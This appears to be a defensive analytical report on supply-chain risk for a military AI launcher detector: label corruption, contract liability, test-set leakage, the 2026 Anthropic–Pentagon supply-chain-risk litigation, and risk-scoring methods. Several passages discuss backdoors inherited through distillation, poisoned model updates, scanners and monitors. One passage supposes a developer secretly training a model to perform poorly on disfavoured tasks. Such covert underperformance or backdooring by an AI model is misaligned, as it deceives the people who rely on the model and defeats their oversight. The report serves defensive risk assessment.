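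Hash checks and label audits would not reveal anything wrong with these photographs. Analysts have a better chance of detecting the deception if they compare the photographs with evidence the enemy did not prepare for, such as a thermal image or a photograph from an unexpected flight.

Sellers of commercial satellite images hold the data before the government does. NSA advises buyers to check a dataset as far as they can before ingesting it, sign it on arrival, and consider requiring the provider to certify that it contains no known compromised data. A seller that has not noticed an intrusion can honestly sign that certificate. Buying images of the same site from a second company would make tampering harder, since an intruder would have to alter both sets, but a dummy launcher placed at the site would appear in both.

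Support contractors can accidentally corrupt data when they convert it to another format. Sweet describes such an error in pricing data in *Appeal of DynCorp International LLC*, a ruling by the board that hears military contract disputes. A subcontractor, L3 Vertex, exported records of spare parts for Air Force training aircraft from its database and reformatted them. Someone there apparently switched the codes for two bases, and the Air Force passed the files to companies bidding for the next contract.

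The disputed entries made up 25 of the 18,930 rows in one quarterly report, or about 0.13%. But the parts were expensive, so the winning bidder, DynCorp, set its price for one base too low. It discovered the error in 2014, four years after that quarter, when it investigated why it was losing money.

A support contractor could just as easily switch the codes for "launcher" and "truck" in a label file. An L3 manager found the parts error by comparing the report with the original database, so a program should keep a copy of the data from before each conversion. The report also conflicted with the Air Force's other files, because it showed parts for one aircraft model going to a base where that model was not stationed. A program could also look for launchers labeled at sites where other intelligence indicates there are none.

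Filtering is harder to check than labeling because a deleted image leaves no wrong label to find. A support contractor that removes blurred photographs might remove most of the images of launchers under camouflage nets, and every remaining label could still be correct. The program office needs a list of the images the contractor removed, with the reasons.

Programs also reuse one another's labels. An earlier program that only counted traffic may have told its labelers to mark every wheeled vehicle as a truck, which was correct for that program but is wrong for a launcher detector. ODNI says users of inherited data must understand where it came from, how others collected and transformed it, and whether an adversary could have accessed it. If several programs reuse a corrupted dataset, they share a common-cause compromise, even if each has its own prime contractor.

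Once the detector is in service, its output may become new training data. Suppose it detects 100 launchers but labels 20 of them as trucks, and analysts check only the boxes marked "launcher". All 20 mistakes then become training labels, and retraining reinforces them. AFCEA's *Securing the Artificial Intelligence Supply Chain May Require an Abundance of AI* raises a related concern that users could deliberately poison chatbots that continue to train on conversations.

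NSA calls for new verification every time new data or user feedback enters a model. It also offers a rule of thumb that slow changes in performance are more likely to come from natural drift and abrupt ones from an attack. The rule helps decide what to investigate first, but an enemy that knows it can introduce changes slowly.

### Who answers for defective data

US contract rules treat property and information separately, and neither set contains a general promise that training data is accurate. The main property clause is *52.245-1 Government Property* (2021) in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. It bases the contract's dates on the expectation that furnished property will arrive on time and be suitable for the work. The contractor must report any shortage, damage or other discrepancy in writing when it receives the property, and recommend what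 to do about it.

If the property is unsuitable, the contractor can make a timely written request for a remedy. The government then arranges a repair, replacement or other solution at its own expense and considers adjusting the contract. The government can avoid this obligation by offering the property "as is". The contractor may then inspect it first but pays for any repairs.

The clause covers only tangible property and excludes software and intellectual property. It would cover a damaged disk but probably not false labels on an undamaged one. The FAR's overhauled text, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Part 45* (2025), keeps the exclusion. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 45* (2026) has required contracting officers to use the overhauled text since March 2026.

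The Department treats mapping and charting data as property, including data in photographic and digital formats, so this category may include some aerial images. A contractor may copy the data only as far as the contract requires and must return or destroy whatever is left at the end. These rules again protect custody of the data. Destroying the contractor's copy could make a later error harder to trace, unless the government keeps its own copy and the hashes of what it sent.

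The rule for government-furnished information is in DFARS, the defense supplement to the FAR. *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2025) governs technical data and software that carry another company's legend, a notice restricting their use. It does not guarantee their accuracy or require the contractor to report errors, so a program that wants such reports should ask for them in the contract.

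Case law may sometimes protect a contractor. The Federal Circuit's *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* restates a 1918 Supreme Court rule that a builder bound to follow the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. WSHB's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Limits of Design Liability in GSA Contract Dispute* explains that the rule applies when specifications dictate how to do the work, but not when they only set the result.

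By analogy, the government might be responsible for false labels if the contract ordered the prime contractor to train on a named dataset without changing it. The government probably would not be responsible if the contract required the detector to find 90% of launchers and offered the dataset as an aid. The analogy is uncertain because the case concerned a building rather than a dataset.

In the DynCorp ruling, the board decided that DynCorp was entitled to corrected prices because both sides had wrongly believed the report was accurate and the contract did not put the risk of that mistake on DynCorp. The files had no disclaimer, and DynCorp's proposal had said it assumed the data was complete and correct. The case did not concern training data, but a prime contractor could include a similar statement about labels in its proposal.

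The board also found it reasonable for DynCorp to overlook a subtle inconsistency in so much data. This approach may divide costs fairly, but it gives contractors little financial reason to look for subtle errors. Correcting the price also doesn't help a unit that missed a launcher.

Who pays for bad labels may depend on how the labels reach the prime, though the detector learns the same errors either way. Bradley's *Government Does Not Warrant Performance of Specified Sources* (2023) describes a ruling that a prime is responsible for its suppliers' performance even when the government told it which ones to use. So if the government tells the prime to hire a particular labeler, the prime will probably bear the cost of bad labels. If the government buys the labels itself and furnishes them, as it can under Sequoia, the prime has a stronger argument that the government should pay.

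### How data rights can block a second look

A program office that doubts its labels may want another company to check them, but the first labeler's rights can hinder this. *27.7103-6 Contract clauses*, an instruction to contracting officers, covers cases where the government provides data that carries another contractor's legend.

Under the DFARS clause, a prime that receives data with a "limited rights" legend may use it only for its own contract. It needs written permission from the company named in the legend to show the data to anyone not already authorized to see it. If the labels had this legend, the prime might need the labeler's permission to have the labels checked. With a "government purpose rights" legend, the prime could share the labels with a subcontractor that needed them for the contract and had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

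Government employees can usually still inspect data that a contractor has marked as restricted. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a ruling for Boeing that allows contractors to mark technical data to restrict third parties' use of it, provided the marking does not restrict the government's own rights. But a program office is unlikely to have enough trained staff to relabel thousands of images.

The government could instead bring in a support contractor hired to give independent advice. According to the Federal Register, that company must agree to nondisclosure duties before it sees proprietary data, and the data's owner can sue it directly for a breach. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) excludes companies affiliated with the prime contractor, with a subcontractor directly under it, or with a direct competitor of either. If the labeler is the prime or a direct subcontractor,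 its competitors are probably excluded, although they are the companies best equipped to check its labels.

When the government buys labels, it can avoid this problem by obtaining the right to share them with any auditor it chooses. A June 2026 proposal from the General Services Administration, which runs government-wide contracts, takes a similar approach. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) report that it includes strict government ownership of data, but it covers only large language models and is not a defense rule. According to Alston & Bird, another law firm, the proposal also counts whatever the model generates under the contract as government data. Owning that output would make it easier for the government to re-examine, but would not make it more likely to be correct.

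### Keeping the test set independent

The government's control over data is especially valuable for testing. In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, written at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the Department of Defense, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) recommend that a separate evaluator test each model on data its developer has never seen. Otherwise a model that has memorized the test may score higher than one that works better in the field. They had observed many cases in which the defense community did not follow such practices.

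The NSA says that training and evaluation data should not overlap. The government should divide aerial photographs between the two sets by flight or site, because frames taken seconds apart show nearly the same scene.

A test set loses much of its value if the same labeler also labeled the training data. Suppose the labeler marks launchers under nets as trucks, and these make up 20% of the launchers in both datasets. A detector that learns these labels perfectly will score 100% on the test while finding only 80% of the launchers. A second labeler could reveal the problem, unless they work from the same faulty instructions. Both labelers may also fail to recognize a good dummy launcher in a photograph, so some test images should show scenes the government arranged itself, such as real and dummy launchers parked on its own training range.

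A test can also be less reliable when the model's developer writes it. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), which presents a language model for military use, describes test questions produced by the same automated process as the training data. Military experts reviewed only some of these questions, and the researchers acknowledge that even those may still be biased. They also had experts write other questions without AI help, which costs much more. The developer keeps the tests secret for national security reasons, although US military members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Secrecy limits leaks to outsiders, but the developer still has the questions used to judge its own model.

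If test images leak into the training data, the score no longer measures how well the detector handles new images. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that developers who know exactly how a test works may raise their score without improving the model. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that testing a hosted model requires sending the test data to someone else's servers, which creates another opportunity for leaks. The same paper describes a test with a public half and a secret half. A model that does much better on the public half may have trained on it.

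*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) notes that even the scores can reveal information if a developer takes the test often enough. Suppose a prime contractor submits 20 versions of the detector that each find 80% of launchers in actual use, and the test set contains 50 launchers. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will score about 90% by luck. A program office that accepts this version will overestimate its performance, even though nobody cheated and no image leaked.

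Brown and colleagues propose using a new test set each time or testing the delivered model without sharing the data. New test sets may be hard to obtain, because testing can require more data than is feasible to collect (*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025). For a rare vehicle like the launcher, the government may have to set aside some of its few good photographs before any contractor sees them, even though this leaves fewer for training.

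## On what grounds should a stage be trusted?

Trusting a stage means acting on an assumption about it that nobody has fully checked. A program can base that assumption on who the supplier is, how the supplier works, or what the program can verify about the delivered item. It can also decline to trust the stage and design the system to limit the harm from a failure there.

### Who the supplier is

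A supplier's ownership, nationality and clearances give some idea of who could pressure it. Section 1532 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 applies this test to AI. It bars the Department of Defense from using or buying AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek or its funder, High Flyer. The secretary of defense can waive the ban case by case, for research and evaluation or for work such as counterterrorism.

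Published summaries differ on how much further the ban goes. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as also covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes a narrower ban on DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder. In Kraus's account, the secretary only has to consider restricting AI from other companies that are based in or influenced by adversary nations, or that support the Chinese military.

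A ban of this kind works best when the supplier's government could order it to plant a backdoor and no test could rule one out. The second condition roughly holds for very large language models, since the best scanners cover only much smaller ones. If other models are available, the program loses little by excluding the supplier, and it avoids any backdoor without having to find it.

A derivative model can get around the ban without anyone intending it. Suppose a startup in Texas downloads an open DeepSeek model, fine-tunes it to summarize reports, and sells it under a new name. The buyer sees an American company and a file whose checksum matches nothing DeepSeek released, although most of what the model learned came from the original. If the startup hands over the weights, an engineer can compare them with DeepSeek's and may find them nearly the same.

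Distillation is harder to trace. When the startup trains a different model on answers from DeepSeek's model, the new model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, so comparing the weights doesn't reveal the connection. The new model can still inherit something harmful, as the student model in Jha and colleagues' experiment inherited a backdoor through its teacher's labels.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the provenance of every earlier model used in training, including models used for distillation and whatever those models were built from. The record's reliability depends on the honesty of each party that adds to it. Neither Kraus nor the Congressional Research Service says how many steps removed from DeepSeek a model must be for the ban not to apply, so a program that wants to comply should ask its supplier about both the base model and any model it was distilled from.

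Ownership can also matter when the code looks clean. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes easyjson, a widely used software library that drew scrutiny in 2025 because engineers at the Russian company VK developed it. The US Treasury had sanctioned VK's chief executive in 2022. Nobody found anything malicious in the library, but ownership shows who will control the next version, which can't be learned by inspecting today's code.

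This ground is weak against an attacker who works through a supplier with an excellent background. In 2020, hackers compromised the update system of SolarWinds, a software company, and gained access to many government networks. The US cybersecurity agency attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A ban on Russian software would have made no difference, because the customers were buying from an American company they had good reason to trust.

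### How the supplier works

A program that receives thousands of labels a day can't check them all, so it may rely on the supplier's working practices. An auditor can find out who can edit a finished label, whether a second person approves each delivery, and how quickly the firm removes the accounts of staff who leave. Unlike a test of a single file, a good audit result applies to future deliveries as well as past ones. Section 1513 of the same act will turn some practices of this kind into contract requirements.

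Security practices don't stop an attacker who follows them. A contributor to XZ Utils, a free data compression tool included in most versions of Linux, spent about three years earning the right to approve changes to it and then inserted a backdoor. Just Security calls this an attack that used governance as a weapon, since the attacker had legitimate authority over the project by the end. Requiring a second, independent person to approve every release might have made the attack harder, although a patient intelligence service could supply that person too.

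Good practices also can't correct bad instructions, such as those that lead every worker to mislabel launchers under camouflage nets.

### What the program can verify about the delivered item

Verification does not depend on the supplier's honesty. The prime contractor can confirm for itself that the detector it loads today is the one the test team accepted. Verification works well for a narrow claim about a fixed file, but it is much less reliable for a broad claim, such as that the weights contain no backdoor, because a scanner checks only for the kinds of backdoor its designers thought of.

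The XZ Utils backdoor shows how a check can miss a real attack. It was inside a legitimate component, so a list of the system's components would have looked normal, and automated tools did not find it. An investigator found it in 2024 after noticing that a computer was using far more processing power than it should.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a more systematic version of what that investigator did. During training and validation, engineers record which functions of the machine learning software a model normally calls, then watch for deviations once the model is in use. Like the monitor that Digregorio and colleagues built, this could catch a model that steals data but not one that mislabels launchers.

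### Designing for a bad stage

A program can also assume that a stage will fail. It might buy two vehicle detectors from different suppliers and have an analyst look at every photograph that either one flags. If each detector misses 10% of launchers and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of launchers. The program has to pay for a second contract, and the analyst sees more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of the empty photographs, the analyst has to look at nearly 10% of them.

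A common-cause compromise removes this protection, since two suppliers that train on the same labels may miss the same 10% of launchers. Redundancy also doesn't protect confidentiality. A second labeler gives an enemy another place to steal the images, and no later stage can undo a leak.

Complete distrust would be too expensive to apply everywhere. Just Security argues that full government control of the software supply chain is neither feasible nor desirable, and would limit detailed reviews of who controls the software to the most critical systems. For the vehicle detector, two independent models may be worth the money if the output feeds directly into targeting, but probably not if analysts already study every photograph.

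### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026, the Department designated Anthropic, the American supplier that develops the Claude language models, as a supply chain risk after vetting the company, certifying its service and testing its models. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

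Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the undisputed background. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received the highest level of cloud security certification for unclassified work, and a month later the Department's AI office signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

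Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

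The Department objected to a vendor having a veto over lawful military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesperson as saying that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Judging by those statements, much of the disagreement was about who should set the limit.

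Two events added to the Department's distrust. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, Anthropic told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Later, while talking to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

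Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to accept the Department's terms. That day, after Anthropic had refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on two laws that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both.

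Michael's four-page memo gave the Department's reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation, and that the Department would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party. Anthropic responded with evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

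### What the courts decided

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not an open position on contract terms.

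The government had argued that judging supply chain risk fell within the Department's expertise, and that it could not trust Anthropic with the integrity of its models because the company had been hostile in the press. Lin found no explanation of how a public refusal would lead to secret sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, which Lin considered inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The ruling left the Department free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

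It also left the second designation in place. The Department had reaffirmed its decision on June 3 (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). In early September, Michael said publicly that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in this case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department had ample support for its decision. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The argument over the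 overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, and had given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains how the judges disagreed. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and did not require a bad motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at people who commit subversive acts by deception.

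The two courts also emphasized different facts. Lin found that the military usage policy was purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Department was using Claude. Katsas relied on restrictions inside the model. These findings are compatible, because a developer can train a model to refuse some tasks and leave other limits to the contract. One refusal the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the version for national security customers. Anthropic then worked with the agency to allow the tasks.

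On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

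### Whether a restriction is the same kind of threat as sabotage

The appeals court decided what the secretary may lawfully treat as a supply chain risk. It did not have to estimate how likely Anthropic was to sabotage a model, but a threat model requires that estimate. A supplier can limit or change what its model does in several ways, some of which are much easier for a customer to detect than others.

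| What the supplier does | When the customer can find out | What the customer can do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids a use in the contract | Before signing | Negotiate, or buy another model for that use |
| Trains the model to refuse certain tasks | During testing, if the testers try those tasks | Test the tasks the mission needs |
| Stops supplying new versions | When it happens, or earlier if the contract requires notice | Keep the accepted version and prepare a replacement |
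| Changes or shuts off a model it hosts | Immediately for a shutdown, perhaps never for a subtle change | Run a fixed copy on government computers |
| Hides a backdoor in a new version | Perhaps never | Scan each version and compare it with an independent model |

The case for treating all of these alike is that they can have the same effect. If a model refuses an urgent task, the unit still lacks the answer it needed, even if the refusal came from a company's principles. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk without any intent to sabotage.

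The case against counting open restrictions as sabotage is that they give the customer time to plan. In Henderson's view, which CCIA quotes, the majority's reading treats any contractor willing and able to enforce terms the Department finds too strict as a certain manipulator. Many suppliers attach conditions to their licenses, and a threat model that counted every such condition as sabotage would fill up with terms already disclosed in the contract.

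A supplier's open refusal and its secret sabotage of a model should be separate entries, even where their effects are the same, because they need different controls and their likelihoods rest on different evidence. A backdoor scanner doesn't address a restrictive contract term, and a contract that allows every lawful use doesn't prevent a poisoned update. Anthropic's refusal made it nearly certain that the company would not agree to the two disputed uses, but it was weak evidence that the company would secretly damage a model. A supplier in a bitter dispute may have more motive to do harm, but it also has a great deal to lose, and an open refusal gives it less reason to act in secret. The litigation produced no data that would settle whether the dispute made sabotage more likely.

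A developer might train a model to perform poorly on tasks the developer disapproves of and not tell the customer. Even if the motive were benign, the customer would be as badly off as if a saboteur had done it. Disclosure therefore matters more than motive when choosing controls. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned of a related risk at the May 2026 hearing, a "very real prospect of new red lines". A contract can reduce that risk by requiring notice of new restrictions and letting the customer keep the version it has already accepted.

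Suppliers other than Anthropic can also change their models. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A program that replaces Claude with a model whose developer accepts all lawful uses can delete the first row of the table for that supplier, but it has to fill in the other four again.

Two days after the designation, the Department's chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which shows how much the Department depended on them. A program that had planned for losing a supplier would have had a tested replacement ready, which would help equally if the supplier went bankrupt or suffered a cyberattack.

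### A trust record for each boundary

A program can keep its assumptions visible by writing a short trust record for every trust boundary. The first entry states the assumption specifically enough that a check could show it to be false, such as "Only cleared employees can open the images" rather than "The labeler is reliable."

The next entry in the record is the evidence, which may be "none." The entry after that is who produced the evidence, because a compromised firm can write itself a clean report. In the Anthropic case, neither the risk assessment nor the main evidence that Anthropic could not reach its deployed models came from an independent source, though both may have been accurate. The official who assessed the risk was also negotiating the contract, although the Department's regulations assigned that assessment to a different under secretary. The evidence about access came from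 Anthropic's own head of public sector.

The record also needs the age of the evidence and a note of what would make it obsolete. A fixed expiry date isn't enough, because a new owner, a new subcontractor or a new model version can undo last week's evidence. The final entry is what would follow if the assumption were false, including whether any later stage would catch the problem. For the vehicle detector, with invented details, the records might look like this:

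| Trust boundary | Assumption | Evidence | Produced by | Age | If false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to prime | The photographs are unchanged since the flight | Matching hashes | Program office | 2 months | The detector learns from altered images |
| Prime to labeler | Only cleared employees can open the images | Access logs | Labeler | 1 week | An enemy learns which sites the aircraft photographed |
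| Labeler to prime | At least 90% of launchers have the right name | 46 of 50 hidden test launchers correct | Prime | 3 weeks | The detector reports launchers as trucks |
| Model supplier to prime | The weights contain no backdoor | A clean scan of the downloaded model | Prime | 5 months, before fine-tuning | An enemy can hide launchers at will |
| Prime to government | The delivered detector is the one that passed the test | Matching checksum | Test team | 1 day | The test results don't apply |

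The fourth row needs attention first. The consequence is severe, an ordinary acceptance test would probably miss the problem, and the scan was done before fine-tuning, which can activate a hidden backdoor. Scanning the fine-tuned model again would take little effort. The evidence in the second row is weaker than it looks because the labeler wrote the logs. If the labelers worked on the prime's computers, the prime could use its own logs instead.

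Each record should cover one property, since evidence for one may be worthless for another. For example, a labeler may have a Top Secret clearance and a spotless history. Investigators have looked for signs that this person might leak secrets or work for a foreign government, but they have not tested whether the person can recognize a launcher under a net. Suppose the prime mixes 50 images already known to show launchers into the person's work, and the person labels 12 of the launchers as trucks, all of them under nets. The program can still trust this labeler with secret images, but it should have someone else check the launcher labels.

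A retired vehicle specialist without a clearance might correctly identify 49 launchers of the same kind in published photographs. The program can't show the specialist the government's images, but it could ask the specialist to write the instructions on netted launchers using public pictures, then give those instructions to the cleared staff.

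## How can likelihood be scored when some stages are hidden?

A trust record shows what would happen if an assumption were false, but to decide where to spend money, a program office also needs to know how likely the assumption is to be false. The office has evidence for some stages of the vehicle detector, such as the labeler's results on hidden test images, but it may not even know the name of the company responsible for other stages.

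### Two kinds of likelihood and a five-by-five grid

Standard practice in the US government, described in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), is to split likelihood into two parts. An assessor first estimates how likely an adversary is to attempt an attack within a stated period, based on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. The assessor then estimates how likely the attempt is to cause harm, which depends on the system's weaknesses and safeguards. Finally, the assessor combines the two estimates into an overall likelihood.

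Suppose a foreign intelligence service is eager to recruit a worker at one labeling firm, but three people there label every image independently. An attempt is likely, but it probably wouldn't cause harm. Another firm doesn't check its labels, but no foreign service knows that it works for the military. Both firms might get the same overall score, though the second firm's score should rise sharply once its customer's name leaks.

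Defense programs usually put the result on a grid. The Department of Defense's *RIO Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) gives each risk a level from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and consequence, and the square where the two levels meet marks the risk as low, moderate or high. NIST also has five levels but divides them very differently.

| Level | Department of Defense, probability | NIST, score out of 100 |
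|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | Over 80%, up to 99% | 96–100 |
| 4 | Over 60%, up to 80% | 80–95 |
| 3 | Over 40%, up to 60% | 21–79 |
| 2 | Over 20%, up to 40% | 5–20 |
| 1 (lowest) | Over 1%, up to 20% | 0–4 |

The grid suits ordinary program risks, such as a late delivery, better than attacks by a supplier. Most estimates for a supply chain attack would probably fall in the bottom row, where a 2% risk and a 20% risk get the same level. Programs may change the percentages, but then their scores are hard to compare. For example, the lowest row in MITRE's *Risk Management Toolkit* covers 0 to 10%, so a 15% risk falls in the bottom row of the Department's grid but in a higher row of MITRE's.

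NIST cautions that its likelihood numbers are scores that assessors assign from evidence and judgment, not true probabilities. In its table for combining them, a "low" likelihood of an attempt (at most 20) and a "very high" likelihood of harm after an attempt give a "moderate" overall likelihood (at least 21). Probabilities couldn't combine this way, because an attack with at most a 20% chance of being attempted can't have more than a 20% chance of being attempted and causing harm. A program therefore shouldn't put these scores into a formula meant for probabilities.

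### Scoring attacks from a questionnaire

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) provides a more detailed method for assessing attacks on machine learning. The system's owner picks one attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and answers 33 questions. Four are about the system, 11 are about how severe different kinds of harm would be, and 18 are about conditions that help or hinder an attack, such as how easily the attacker could tamper with the labeling.

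The method turns the answers about conditions into numbers from 0 to 1. For each type of attack, it multiplies the numbers for the conditions that the attack depends on:

feasibility = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

An attack that depends on many difficult conditions therefore gets a very low number. FRAME then puts the results on a logarithmic scale and stretches them so that the least feasible attack scores 0 and the most feasible scores 1. It multiplies this by the attack's average success rate in published experiments on similar systems:

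L = rescaled feasibility × published success rate

FRAME calculates L separately for digital attacks, which go through a computer, and physical attacks, such as placing an object in front of a camera. It combines the two values as 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical), then multiplies the result by severity to give a score from 0 to 10. The printed severity formula appears to be wrong, because its result falls as the harms get worse, while the text describes the opposite. Users should check this step before relying on the scores.

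Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six civilian systems, including an email malware filter and a satellite communications system. Developers and researchers who worked on each system answered the questions and said whether they agreed with the top-ranked attacks. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning then rated the results together and gave them an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy.

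This is evidence that the rankings look sensible to people who know the field. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the specialists saw the rankings before rating them, and nobody compared the scores with past attacks. In at least five of the six cases, the chosen attacker was an outsider who used the service or sent it data, so the evaluation barely tests how well FRAME would score a hired labeler or a model supplier.

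FRAME also leaves out whether an attacker wants to carry out an attack. It assesses only whether the attacker could, so it mostly covers the second of NIST's two likelihoods. Smith and Ingram point out that academic attacks may fail in real-world situations, and that an intruder with access to the computers often has easier ways to do the same harm. FLIP's success rate of more than 99% on everyday photographs therefore doesn't mean a program has a 99% chance of suffering such an attack.

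The rescaling makes it hard to compare suppliers. Suppose the program office fills in one questionnaire for the labeler and another for the model supplier. The easiest attack in each gets a feasibility of 1, even if corrupting the labels would be far easier than corrupting the model. Shapira and colleagues suggest merging the ranked lists when a system contains several models, but a merged list would have the same problem.

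The program office may be unable to answer some of the questions, and the printed questionnaire has no "don't know" option. An official who has never seen the labeler's procedures must still choose something between "very easy" and "very hard". "Unknown" is an option only for how much the attacker knows about the model, where it means the attacker knows nothing. If an official picks it because the office doesn't know what the labeler knows, FRAME will usually give every white-box attack a score of zero, which makes the system look safer.

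A program can avoid this by filling in the questionnaire twice, once with the most reassuring plausible answers and once with the most worrying ones. If an attack ranks near the top both times, the missing answers don't matter much. If it moves from near the bottom to near the top, the office should find out more before it relies on either score.

### Four known stages and one undisclosed subcontractor

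A worked example shows how much one hidden stage can matter. Suppose a program office estimates the chance that an adversary will compromise each stage of the vehicle detector in the year before delivery. All the figures are invented: 2% for the prime contractor, 5% for the labeler, 3% for the pretrained model and 1% for the government's data. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is

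1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99) = 10.6%

This is twice the figure for the worst stage but still falls in the bottom row of the Department's grid. The 1% for government data isn't in any row, because the bottom row starts above 1%.

The period matters as much as the percentages, so NIST tells assessors to state it. If the same risks applied independently in each of three years, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 28.5%. An official who compared one supplier's annual score with another's score for a three-year contract could easily choose the wrong supplier.

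Now suppose the labeler may have passed some of the work to a subcontractor it hasn't disclosed. The office can't justify a single figure for this company, but it thinks the chance of a compromise there is somewhere between 0 and 20%. If q is that chance, the total becomes

1 − 0.894 × (1 − q)

which gives anything from 10.6% to 28.5%. One unknown company accounts for the whole width of this range, and at the top end it contributes more than the four known stages together.

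The office should have a reason for each end of the range. Zero is right if the subcontractor doesn't exist, and 20% would need a situation such as an open crowd platform whose workers can edit labels without a second check. The office can then work out how different answers from the labeler would narrow the range. The 0% and 20% figures are also invented.

| What the labeler says | Chance of a compromise at the subcontractor | Chance of at least one compromise |
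|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–20% | 10.6–28.5% |
| There is no subcontractor | 0% | 10.6% |
| It schedules the work but can't open the label files | 0–1% | 10.6–11.5% |
| Its vetted staff edit labels | 2–8% | 12.4–17.7% |
| It uses an open crowd to edit labels | 5–20% | 15.1–28.5% |

The table takes each answer as true. An office that doubts an answer should keep a wider range until it has evidence.

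All these totals assume that the compromises are independent. If the office doesn't know how they are related, the figures for the four known stages give only a range for the chance of at least one compromise. That chance is at least 5%, the largest single figure, and at most 11%, the sum of all four. It would be 5% if the other stages were compromised only when the labeler was, for instance because an intruder used the labeler's network to reach them. It would be 11% if no two compromises ever happened together. Adding the subcontractor widens the range to between 5% and 31%.

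Whether the stages fail independently thus matters far more for the chance that all of them fail than for the chance that at least one does, which changes only modestly. If the four known stages are independent, the chance that all four fail is about three in ten million. If they are not, it could be as high as 1%, the chance of the least likely single failure.

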